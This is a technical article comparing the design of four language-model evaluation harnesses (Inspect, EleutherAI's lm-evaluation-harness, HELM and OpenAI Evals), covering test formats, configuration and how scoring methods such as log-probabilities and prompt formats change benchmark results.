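# The Inspect Evaluation Framework: Design and Architecture Compared with Earlier Harnesses

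## What an evaluation harness does, and the four compared here

An evaluation harness is software that gives test items to a language model, collects and scores its answers, and reports the results. Researchers use harnesses to compare models, and developers use them to check their own. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, mostly ones built by others, built Inspect in Python and made it public in May 2024. (AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) Three well-known harnesses came before Inspect: the lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford University, and OpenAI Evals.

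### One question, from data file to score

A small example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation contains all the basic parts. It starts from a data file, a table with one column for the input and one for the target. In one row Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The target column holds a single word, "pantry". The rows imitate the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can infer other people's false beliefs. (This row is an easy one, since Hannah moved the sweater herself.)

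Inspect reads each row into a *sample*, which contains an input for the model and a target that describes a good answer. A *solver* then works towards an answer. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and keeps the reply. The example chains three solvers. The first rewrites the prompt so that the model reasons before it answers, the second calls the model, and the third has the model criticise its reply and try again.

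The *scorer* then compares the answer with the target and gives it a value. Suppose the model replies that Hannah will go to the pantry because she put the sweater there. That is right, but a test for an exact match with "pantry" would mark it wrong. The example therefore uses model-graded scoring, in which a language model checks whether the reply agrees with the target. Once every sample has a score, the harness computes a *metric* over all of them, such as accuracy (the share of right answers) or its standard error, and writes the run to a log file.

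A *task* consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The user runs it with one command that names the task's file and a model, such as GPT-4. To test a different company's model, or one on the user's own machine, the user changes only the model name. The harness reaches each model through a *model provider*, which is either a company's interface or a local program.

Some tests require the model to do more than reply. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, it has to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of text. The model then works as an *agent*, calling tools in a loop and using the results to decide what to do next. The prompts, tools and control code around it are its *scaffold*. The commands it requests run in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that they can't damage the tester's computer. A *transcript* records the messages, tool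 calls, errors and scores of one sample in order. In the current edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, such an exercise has a dataset, a solver and a scorer, just as the question about the sweater does. The solver is now an agent with a command line, and the scorer looks for the hidden string in the agent's answer.

### Why the software affects the score

A competent programmer could write a loop that does all this for one benchmark in an afternoon, but the loop would contain dozens of small decisions, some of which change the score a great deal.

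*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for five open models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in two common formats. In one, the model sees lettered options and picks a letter. In the other, called "cloze", the model sees only the question, and the harness checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% in the cloze format and 81.3% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% in the cloze format to 25.9% with letters, roughly what guessing gives on four options.

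EleutherAI's own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, scored 72.4% on the easier half of the same benchmark in the cloze format and 26.5% with letters. If letters had been the custom when the model came out, Biderman and colleagues write, they could well have decided that their training data was worthless and spent their time debugging the wrong problem.

Scores also depend on how results are averaged. MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. Averaging over questions and averaging over subjects give results several percentage points apart, and researchers often don't report which they used. Biderman and colleagues also cite a comparison of MMLU as implemented in HELM, in the lm-evaluation-harness and in the original code. The three implementations gave different scores and ranked the models differently.

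A harness fixes the small decisions in shared code, so that two scores from the same version of the same task are comparable. It can't make a score correct in any absolute sense. The four projects differ in which of these decisions they leave to the user.

### EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness

EleutherAI had a version of its harness in circulation by 2021. The main need then was to evaluate base models, which have only learned to continue text and have not been tuned for conversation. Researchers tested these models "few-shot", by putting a few solved examples before each question. Much of the method came from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which described the tests in some detail but did not include code, so every other group had to rebuild them. The lm-evaluation-harness gave those groups a shared implementation.

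Biderman and colleagues call the Language Model Evaluation Harness an "orchestration library". It is meant to run any benchmark on any model. It does not prescribe which benchmarks matter, but it provides a default configuration for running each task, which users can override. A task can request the log-probability of a given answer (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it), the same measure averaged over a long document, or newly generated text. The first two require access to the model's probabilities, which is easy to get with open base models and often impossible with commercial ones.

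When conventions conflict, the maintainers prioritize agreement among people who train models over a benchmark's official code. Trainers are harder to persuade than testers, and many don't let outsiders run their models in the form they report, so copying their procedure is the only way to get a fair comparison. This is in some tension with the same paper's criticism that developers "grade their own homework", since the rule gives those developers' methods priority in everyone else's evaluations. It is probably still the right rule for a project meant to produce scores comparable with published ones.

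### HELM

In November 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models took nearly the opposite approach with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The team began with a taxonomy of everything one might want to measure, and chose from it 16 core "scenarios" (uses such as answering questions about news articles) and seven kinds of metric. It then ran the tests itself on 30 models from 12 organisations, so HELM is a set of tests with published results as well as a piece of software. The first round took 4,939 runs and about 12 billion tokens of text. Commercial models cost $38,001 in fees, and open ones used about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

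The argument for this work was that earlier testing had been patchy. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models accounted for the rest. The first figure overstates earlier coverage in one respect, because Liang and colleagues counted any published result, under any conditions, even where the testers had first trained the model on the task. But they also picked the 16 scenarios, so the figure measures overlap with their selection, and a model with many results on other datasets could still have low coverage.

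Their more specific findings don't depend on that selection. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. The team knew of no public results for several other models, including Cohere's xlarge and Yandex's YaLM.

The Stanford team gave every model the same plain prompts with five solved examples so that the models could be compared. They acknowledged that better prompting would get stronger results, and left it for later work. Their choice is sensible for a ranking but less suitable for a tester who needs to know the most a model can do. That requires *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or repeated attempts to bring out a model's abilities.

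### OpenAI Evals

OpenAI released its harness, *Evals*, on 14 March 2023, the day it announced GPT-4. Fortune (2023) mentioned it briefly in its report on the model. An early README describes *Evals* as both a framework for evaluating OpenAI's models and an open registry of benchmarks. The registry was unusual because OpenAI wanted users to find weaknesses in the models and submit them as tests, which Analytics India Magazine's *After Whisper, OpenAI Quietly Launches Evals* described as crowd-sourcing. OpenAI stressed writing "as little code as possible" because it expected the tests to come from customers with lists of questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

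The terms for contributors fit that purpose. Contributors released their tests under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and change the material, and OpenAI reserved the right to use the data to improve its service. A contributed test could therefore help fix the weakness it measured, which benefits customers but is a drawback for anyone who wants the test to stay independent of the model. Later versions widened the scope from OpenAI's models to language models in general and, according to OpenAI, to any system built from them, including agents that use tools.

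### Inspect

JJ Allaire developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, according to Husain (2025), *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, an annotated version of a talk by Allaire. Allaire had earlier founded RStudio (now Posit), the company behind much of the software that statisticians use with the R language. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, he says his motive was to give governments, researchers and AI companies a technical foundation for testing frontier models together.

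The first version listed in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Changelog* (2026) is dated 21 April 2024. The public announcement followed on 10 May. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), ministers presented Inspect as the first AI safety testing platform released by a state-backed body for wider use, and offered it to start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments. AISI chose the MIT licence, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, named three open model projects as inspirations, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Pythia.

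The record for the white paper, *Inspect AI* (2024), states two goals: an "excellent developer experience" and evaluations that people can run reproducibly at scale. Allaire's talk adds two more, reuse and a choice between two levels of working. For reuse, a tester can put a solver or scorer into an ordinary Python package, which colleagues can use in their own tests. AISI did this internally with a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model past its refusals. Adding one to an existing test takes a line or two. At the high level of working, the tester picks ready-made parts, as in the sweater example. At the low level, the tester writes a Python function that calls the model, keeps the conversation and handles the tool calls. Inspect still supplies the connections to models, the logging and the parallel running. Husain places advanced agents at this lower level.

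Much of what people now associate with Inspect was missing at release. The changelog allows a fairly exact reconstruction:

| Date in 2024 | Version | What Inspect had or gained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | 0.3.8 | Last version before the announcement: datasets, chains of solvers, tool calls, text-matching and model-graded scorers, log files and a log viewer |
| 15 June | 0.3.15 | Sandboxes for tool code; storage of model replies for reuse |
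| 25 August | 0.3.25 | Transcripts of each sample |
| 6 September | 0.3.26 | "Eval sets", groups of tasks with automatic retries |
| 14 September | 0.3.28 | A built-in general-purpose agent |

The May announcement mentioned tests of "autonomous capabilities", which users could run from the start if they wrote the code themselves. A version from late April even had a hook for shutting down Docker containers after a sample failed (Docker is a common program for running software in isolation). Presumably testers were starting and managing those containers themselves. In May, AISI published a flexible harness for questions and tool use, and ready-made support for agents followed over the next four months.

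### The four projects at the end of 2026

Inspect is changing the fastest of the four. Version 0.3.287 came out on 31 October 2026 and was the eleventh release since 6 October. Four of those releases list breaking changes, so existing tests may need edits. AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, and reports more than 240 contributors.

EleutherAI's harness is still being developed, but more slowly. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) published version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* on 11 May. The online manual, *LM Evaluation Harness*, already has a guide for users leaving the 0.4 series, so a larger revision seems to be under way.

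The last version of HELM listed in Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026) dates from 30 April 2026, and the project went into maintenance a month later. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix significant bugs and accept notable new models and scenarios when they have time, but they add no features or new leaderboard results. According to the policy, existing tests may also break as companies change their interfaces or retire models.

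OpenAI used the name OpenAI Evals for both an open-source repository and a hosted product with a dashboard and an API, so the status of one is easily mistaken for that of the other. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) schedules the hosted product to become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November, after notice on 3 June. OpenAI advises its users to move to Promptfoo, another open-source tool. The timetable does not cover the repository, but the repository also looks dormant. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Evals*, a software listing that draws its figures from GitHub, dates the last code change to mid-April 2026 and reports no releases in the 90 days to mid-November.

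## How a test is described: datasets, tasks and configuration

To add a test to any of the four harnesses, an author supplies the questions and describes what the harness should do with them. The description is a Python function in Inspect, usually a text file of settings in EleutherAI's harness, and a mixture of the two in HELM and OpenAI Evals. The format limits which tests an author can write and affects how much work it takes someone else to check them.

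### A single test item

An Inspect sample requires only an input, which can be a string or a conversation. A conversation can include a system prompt or earlier replies from the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets* guide, the target can be the literal answer or a description of a good answer for a grading model to use. For a multiple-choice question, the author lists the options under `choices` and gives the correct letter as the target. Other information, such as the question's topic, goes under `metadata`.

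Three more fields let a sample describe a task the model does on a computer, such as a hacking exercise, as well as a quiz question. `sandbox` names the isolated environment for the sample, `files` lists what Inspect copies into it, and `setup` holds a script that Inspect runs there for up to five minutes.

Inspect reads samples from CSV and JSON files and from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing datasets and models. Published datasets rarely use Inspect's field names, so an author can map the columns with a `FieldSpec`, for example by setting "problem" as the input and "answer" as the target. If the data also needs converting, the author writes a short function, usually named `record_to_sample`, that builds a sample from each raw record. The UK AI Security Institute's tutorial does this for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday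 scene, because HellaSwag stores the right answer as a number and Inspect expects a letter. Both methods were in the Institute's documentation by July 2024, so this part of Inspect has been fairly stable.

Loading a dataset can be risky because some datasets on Hugging Face include Python code that runs on the tester's machine. Inspect blocks this code unless the test's author sets `trust=True`, and the *CLI Reference* for EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness lists a similar switch.

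HELM takes more work at this stage. The test's author writes a Python class called a Scenario, which produces a list of Instances. According to HELM's *Code Structure*, each Instance has an input and a set of References, which are possible outputs. In a multiple-choice question, every option is a Reference, and a tag marks the correct one. An Instance can also have no correct answer, which makes sense because HELM measures qualities like toxicity as well as accuracy.

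Every Instance belongs to a training, validation or test split. The example scenario in HELM's *Importing Custom Modules* has seven sums, from 1+1 to 7+7, and only the last two are test questions. The other five are included because HELM shows the model five solved examples by default.

The other two harnesses have simpler items. EleutherAI's harness keeps each row as a dictionary of column names and values, and the task file specifies which columns to use. OpenAI Evals reads a JSON Lines file, in which each line is a record with a prompt and an `ideal` answer.

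### The whole test in Inspect

Suppose the author of the sweater test has sorted the stories into an easy file and a hard one. Without its import lines, the task could look like this:

```python
@task                                   # lets Inspect find the test by name
def false_belief(level="easy"):         # a setting the user can change
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset(
            f"stories_{level}.csv",     # picks the easy or the hard file
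            FieldSpec(input="story", target="place"),
        ),
        solver=[chain_of_thought(), generate(), self_critique()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),     # a model judges the answer
        epochs=3,                       # asks each question three times
    )
```

The first line is a decorator, a label that Python attaches to a function. Because `level` is an argument of the function, a user can switch to the hard stories by adding `-T level=hard` to the command. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* guide lists about 25 other options for a Task, including limits on messages, tokens, time and cost, and rules for what happens when a sample fails.

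Testers often want to run someone else's test with one thing changed. Inspect has four layers of settings for this, each overriding the one before: the task's own definition, the Python function `task_with()`, environment variables, and command-line options. From the command line, a tester can change the model, the solver, the limits and the number of repeats, but there is no built-in option for the dataset or the scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Task Configuration* guide explains that replacing either one requires Python code that calls `task_with()`, unless the task's author has provided a parameter for it.

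This division suits elicitation because a tester can try different solvers while keeping the questions and scoring the same. Any preparation that must happen regardless of the solver goes in a separate `setup` step, which Inspect runs even when the tester replaces the main solver.

However, `task_with()` changes the original task instead of making a copy. If a tester loads a task once and derives two versions from it, each with a different agent, both versions end up with the second agent. This may not cause a crash, so the tester would see two similar scores and might conclude that the agents were equally good.

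### The same test as a settings file

In EleutherAI's harness, a version of the sweater test needs no Python at all. The author writes a file in YAML, a plain format for lists of settings:

```yaml
task: false_belief
dataset_path: json
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    test: stories.json
test_split: test
doc_to_text: "{{story}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_target: place
output_type: generate_until
metadata:
  version: 1.0
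```

`doc_to_text` is a template for the prompt. For each row, the harness replaces the part in double braces with the contents of the "story" column. `doc_to_target` names the column with the right answer. This test differs slightly from the Inspect one because the harness scores generated text by exact match unless the author chooses another method.

`output_type` sets the kind of request. Here it is `generate_until`, which has the model write new text. LM Evaluation Harness's *Task Configuration Reference* lists three alternatives based on log-probabilities, including `multiple_choice`, which compares the log-probabilities of the answer options.

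One file can build on another through an `include` line. LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task* shows the file for MMLU's anatomy questions, which has three lines that give the shared template, the task's name and the name of the subject's data. Authors also give each task a version number, which they raise after any change that could make new results incomparable with older ones.

Lettered options used to require a rather ugly template, with a loop that printed "A.", "B." and so on. Authors can now name the columns for the question, the options and the answer, and add a ready-made prompt format. LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats* describes four:

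| Format | What the model sees | What the harness uses as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| `mcqa` | Question and lettered options | The most probable option |
| `cloze` | Question only | The option whose text is most probable |
| `generate` | Question, lettered options and an instruction to end with a letter | The letter in the model's reply |
| `cot` | Question and an instruction to reason step by step | The final answer in the model's reply |

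A user can also choose the format when starting a run by adding a suffix to the task's name, as in `hellaswag@cloze` or `hellaswag@generate`. The suffix now sets the choice between letters and cloze, which changed Mixtral-8x7B's score on ARC Challenge by almost 25 points. This makes it easy to measure how much a score depends on the format. A version number no longer identifies the prompt by itself, so anyone who reports a score should also give the suffix.

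### Mixtures of code and settings

In HELM, the author of a Scenario also writes a "run spec function", a Python function that returns a RunSpec. The RunSpec records the scenario, the metrics and the adapter. The adapter contains the settings for turning Instances into requests, such as the temperature and the number of solved examples.

Users rarely deal with the RunSpec directly. They type a short "run entry" such as `mmlu:subject=anatomy,model=openai/gpt2`, and HELM fills in the rest. One entry can expand into many runs, such as one for every text model in HELM's configuration files, according to HELM's *Run Entries*. According to HELM's description of its output files, it saves each completed RunSpec as a JSON file beside the results, along with the Instances and every request and response. An auditor can therefore read the settings without tracing the Python code. Of the four designs,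 this one probably separates writing a test from checking it most clearly.

As a result, HELM supports a narrower range of tests. Its *Adding New Scenarios* offers examples to copy for multiple-choice questions, short answers, summaries and simple classification. It lists two standard language tasks as unsupported: giving a text several labels and picking out the names in it. Test authors can write their own adapters for other kinds of test, with "limited official support".

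OpenAI Evals requires no new code for a test in a standard format. The user places the questions in the registry's data folder and adds a short YAML file. According to a copy of OpenAI's guide hosted by the software company Spice AI, this file has two entries. The first, under the test's plain name, gives a description and a metric, and points to a versioned name ending in something like `dev.v0`. The second, under the versioned name, gives the Python class that will run the test. OpenAI supplies classes for exact matches, for answers that contain the right text, for looser matches and for grading by a model. Another guide in Spice AI's collection explains that for anything else, the user writes a new class with an `eval_sample` method, which handles one question at a time.

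According to its README, however, OpenAI's project is not accepting contributed tests with custom code, though users can still write such tests for themselves. The likely reason is that custom code takes longer to review. A maintainer can check a list of questions and a few settings in minutes, but has to read a stranger's program closely before anyone runs it.

### Configuration against code

The main advantage of configuration is that the set of possible fields is fixed in advance, so the harness can check a task before running it. The `validate` command in EleutherAI's harness looks for missing fields and undefined metrics, confirms that it can reach the dataset, and fills in the prompt template with sample data. Reviewers can also compare two versions of a YAML file to see which settings changed. These are strong reasons to prefer YAML for a team that runs hundreds of multiple-choice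 tests on every new version of a model.

A settings file still depends on the program that reads it. *Task Configuration*, the guide for the related harness lmms_eval, says exact replication is possible with both the YAML file and the "commit hash", which identifies the precise state of the code.

Configuration handles a test badly when the next step depends on the model's last reply, as almost every step does in an agent test. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes a one-way pipeline in which the harness turns each row into requests, sends them to the model and scores the responses. Inspect's tutorial has a small test that doesn't fit this pattern. The model has to name the capital of Australia but may reply `NEED_HINT` instead, in which case the solver adds a hint to the conversation and calls the model again. In Python this takes an `if` statement and a few more lines,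 but the YAML format has no field for it.

In EleutherAI's harness, task authors can get around the limits of configuration by writing Python. The `!function` marker in a YAML file imports a Python function from the same folder to prepare the data, build the prompt or compute the score. An author can also write the entire task as a Python class. These options are useful, but they weaken the case for configuration, because a reviewer then has to read the Python as well. The harness has a flag that users set to confirm that they understand the risks of tasks that execute arbitrary Python.

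Code has the opposite problem, because a reader may have to follow the function to find out which questions a task uses. In the `false_belief` task above, the `level` setting determines which file Inspect opens, so two people can run the task under the same name but on different questions. Following the function is easy with one parameter, but a long agent test may have many, as well as helper functions spread over several files.

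AISI has responded by adding configuration files to supplement the code. A single YAML file can now hold all the settings for a run, including the task's parameters, the solver and the grading model. A researcher can publish this file with a paper and leave out the model being tested, so others can run the same test on a model of their choice. For simple tests, the owner of a dataset on Hugging Face can describe a complete Inspect task in an `eval.yaml` file, and users can run it from a fixed revision of the dataset.

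Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, has rules that limit the number of parameters. Its *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* tells test authors to expose the options essential to the test and leave general ones, such as the model and the limits, to Inspect's own settings. The collection also keeps a register of tests hosted elsewhere, with the exact commit of each test's code. These measures establish which code and settings produced a score, though they don't make the code easier to understand.

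Python was probably the right starting point for AISI's purposes, because it is easier to add a settings file to a code-based harness than to add loops and branches to a settings format.

### Apollo Research's objection

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, spent three months trying Inspect as a replacement for its own framework. In *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024), it wrote that its framework prioritised type safety and that Inspect did not. Apollo expected this difference to persist and feared that, in the worst case, such disagreements could seriously slow its work. It adopted Inspect anyway because it judged that the benefits of a shared framework outweighed this risk.

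Type safety means that programmers declare the kind of value each variable or field holds, so a checking program can find mismatches before the code runs. This matters more for agent tests than for quizzes, because an untyped program with a misspelt field name in its scoring code may run an agent for hours before failing.

Inspect has since moved some way towards Apollo's position. By October 2025 an author could declare the contents of `metadata` with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The declaration might state, for instance, that every sample has a text category and a numeric confidence. Inspect then validates the records against it. Code that reads the metadata through `metadata_as()` gets an object with known fields, so a type checker can catch a misspelt field name. The values are read-only, so a solver can't alter them by accident. Inspect has a separate store for data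 that changes while a sample runs, and this can be typed in the same way.

All of this is optional. By default, `metadata` is still a dictionary that can contain anything, and the Australian example stores its hint there. The solver looks up the name "hint" only after a model's output requests help. If an author misspelt that name, a trial run with a model that gives the capital unaided would finish without an error, and the mistake would surface only when a weaker model needed the hint.

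Apollo was comparing Inspect with its own framework, but the older public harnesses have similar gaps. EleutherAI's harness declares types for its requests and responses, but each row of data is a dictionary of arbitrary values. HELM's specifications name classes as strings and pass them free-form arguments, which an ordinary type checker can't verify. Apollo also said in 2024 that it was discussing how to manage settings better with the Inspect team. The single-file run configuration is such an improvement, although Apollo's post is not detailed enough to tell whether this is what Apollo had requested.

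## How an answer is obtained: from log-probabilities to solvers

The four harnesses differ most in how they process a question after loading it. EleutherAI's harness can score a multiple-choice test without the model generating any text. HELM uses a fixed procedure to turn every question into a prompt. OpenAI Evals and Inspect pass the question to code that may call the model once or many times before returning an answer.

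### Scoring an answer that the model never writes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In ordinary use, a program picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. A harness can also append a ready-made answer to the prompt and read the probability the model assigns to each of the answer's tokens.

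EleutherAI's harness has three types of request, which EleutherAI's guide to adding new models defines by their inputs and outputs:

- `loglikelihood` takes a context and a continuation. It returns the log-probability of the continuation, and a true-or-false value for whether the model would have written exactly that text by choosing the most probable token every time.
- `loglikelihood_rolling` takes a single text and returns the log-probability of all of it. Researchers use it to measure how well a model predicts ordinary documents.
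- `generate_until` takes a prompt and some settings, and returns what the model writes before it reaches a stop sequence or a maximum length.

For a multiple-choice question, according to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness computes a log-probability for each option, so four options take four `loglikelihood` requests. If *x* is the prompt and option *i* consists of the tokens *a*<sub>i,1</sub>, *a*<sub>i,2</sub> and so on, the option's score is

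$$\ell_i = \sum_{j} \log P(a_{i,j} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,j-1})$$

The harness scores each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. It takes the option with the largest sum as the model's answer. Under an alternative rule, it first divides each sum by the option's length in bytes.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and a model gives these (invented) results:

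| Option | Length in bytes | Summed log-probability | Sum per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | −6.0 | −1.2 |
| The city of Lyon | 16 | −8.0 | −0.5 |

Log-probabilities are negative, so the larger one is closer to zero. Paris has the higher raw sum, since the model assigns it about seven times the probability of Lyon, but Lyon has the higher score per byte, so the harness marks the answer wrong when it uses that score.

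Dividing the sum of log-probabilities by length is meant to offset the advantage of short options, since every extra token lowers the sum. In this example the correction goes too far, because "of" is almost certain to follow "The city", so it barely lowers the sum but still adds to the length. Bytes are a better unit of length than tokens for comparing models, because two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

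Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question. If that were −11.0 for "Paris" and −12.0 for "The city of Lyon", the differences would be 5.0 and 4.0, and Paris would win again. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared this method with the raw sum and with division by the number of characters, which in unaccented English equals the number of bytes. They used 26 small models in four languages, and preferred setups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Dividing by characters did best, but it won only 55% of its comparisons with the alternatives. Subtracting the option's own log-probability separated models from chance most clearly but tracked their progress worst. This evidence only slightly favors one rule over the others,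 so a researcher should probably just report which one produced the score.

### When the model returns only text

All of this requires the log-probability of a text that the tester supplies. Many commercial chat interfaces return only the model's own reply, though some also return a limited set of log-probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, notes that OpenAI's interface gives the log-probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens at each step, and that the answer letters were consistently among them. This is enough to compare A, B, C and D, but not to score "The city of Lyon", because the tester would need the probability of each word given the words before it, and the model may never generate those words.

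EleutherAI's harness offers written answers as a substitute for log-probabilities through the `@generate` suffix, because `generate_until` works with any interface that returns text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics with three options per question, ranked options by log-probability for open models and had closed models write their answers. This was practical, but a gap between the open and closed models could come partly from the difference in method.

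Generation also introduces its own kind of failure, because a model may reach the length limit before it gives an answer. A harness that inherits a short default limit can therefore give a good model a very low score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the maximum length of the reply. With 8 tokens, the model scored 0.08%. With 256, it scored 51.55%, and 59.2% of its replies were still cut off. With 1,024, it scored 93.18%.

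Log-probability scoring avoids this problem because the harness supplies the answer. However, a model scored this way cannot reason before answering. This mattered little for base models that answered in a word or two, but it matters much more for current models, which do much of their reasoning in the text they write before the answer.

### HELM's adaptation step

In HELM, "adaptation" is the step that turns a raw model into a system that makes predictions on test questions. For MMLU, the prompt in Liang and colleagues' paper consists of a line naming the subject, five solved questions, the new question with its lettered options, and finally the word "Answer:". HELM sets the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable token, and allows one token of output, which is taken as the answer even if it isn't a letter.

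HELM's adapter builds all the requests for a scenario before the model receives any of them. It stores them in an object called a ScenarioState, which later holds the replies too. This makes a run easy to examine, but it is awkward for any test in which one request depends on the reply to another.

Liang and colleagues compared three ways of posing a multiple-choice question. In the "joint" method, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the "separate" method, HELM scores each option's text on its own, as EleutherAI's harness does in the cloze format. The "separate-calibrated" method also adjusts for how probable the option is without the question. These are the results for two large models of the time on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

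| Method | OPT (175B) | Anthropic-LM (52B) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate-calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% |

These models score about the same with the separate method, but Anthropic's model leads by almost 39 points with the joint method. The lead is 11 points when each model gets the method that suits it best. The joint method was the best of the three for Anthropic's model and the worst for the other five models in the comparison.

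The best method also depends on the test. On HellaSwag, where the model has to continue a scene, all six models did best with the separate method. OPT scored 79.1% with it and 30.2% with the joint method. This makes sense because scoring continuations is close to what a base model learned to do. Liang and colleagues conclude that their results raise questions about whether treating every model the same way is fair. It is fair in that every model faces the same conditions, but those conditions partly determine the ranking.

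The solved examples are another source of variation. HELM uses the same five for every question in a run, then repeats the run with two other sets. For 24 of 28 models, the typical spread between the best and worst set was under 3 points, but some spreads were much larger. OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on questions about supplied passages when only the examples changed.

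Even the order of the examples can matter. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and got MMLU scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. The order used in the source gave the lowest score. A test of one model and five orders doesn't show how common such swings are, but it suggests that a single run with the default examples is a weak basis for a close comparison.

HELM has a fixed set of built-in adapters. A proposal on Stanford CRFM's issue tracker to allow custom adapters includes cases that the built-in ones handle poorly, such as a test in which a model writes new questions as it goes along.

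### One benchmark, three implementations

In 2023 people noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on Hugging Face's popular public Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran the same models through both, and through HELM.

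All three implementations showed the model the question with its four options, after five solved examples. They differed in how they determined the model's choice:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
- HELM had the model write its most probable token, which had to be the right letter.
- EleutherAI's harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

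The original code is the less strict of the two that use letters alone. If a model's most probable next word is "Zygote", but it gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three, the original code counts the answer as correct and HELM does not.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
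| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points in EleutherAI's harness and dropped from first place to second, behind Falcon-40B. But three models at the bottom of the table, which had been close to the 25% expected from guessing, gained 6 to 10 points when the harness scored full answers. They had probably learned some of the material but couldn't yet match an answer to its letter.

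EleutherAI's prompt also differed slightly, leaving out the line naming the subject and adding the word "Choices:". These differences are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the original code and HELM also used slightly different prompts and their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points. But Hugging Face did not test the wording separately.

Contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began recalculating the leaderboard, which it has since archived after evaluating more than 11,000 models. MMLU scores remained hard to compare after the fix. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and cited Google's announcement of Gemini as an example.

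Verma found a more extreme version of the effect in 2026. On the same 1,000 MMLU questions, a model recorded as Qwen3-14B got these scores:

| How Verma obtained the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Written answer, chat format, no solved examples | 77.2% |
| Written answer, chat format, five solved examples | 75.2% |
| Log-probabilities, plain prompt, five solved examples | 75.8% |
| Log-probabilities of the letters as the first token of a chat reply | 21.1% |

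The last method assumes that a chat model's reply starts with the letter. If it tends to start with something else, the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that position mean very little. The gap between written answers and this method was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a tester can't apply one correction to every model. In the first three rows, methods that suited the model agreed within 2 points, much closer than the 2023 results might suggest.

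Choosing a suitable method is harder when models are still in training. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models, each trained on different data, under two reasonable setups. One used the cloze format and the other used lettered options, and they also differed in how they normalised and averaged the scores. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in opposite order. A developer who used one setup to choose training data would have picked the corpus that ranked last under the other.

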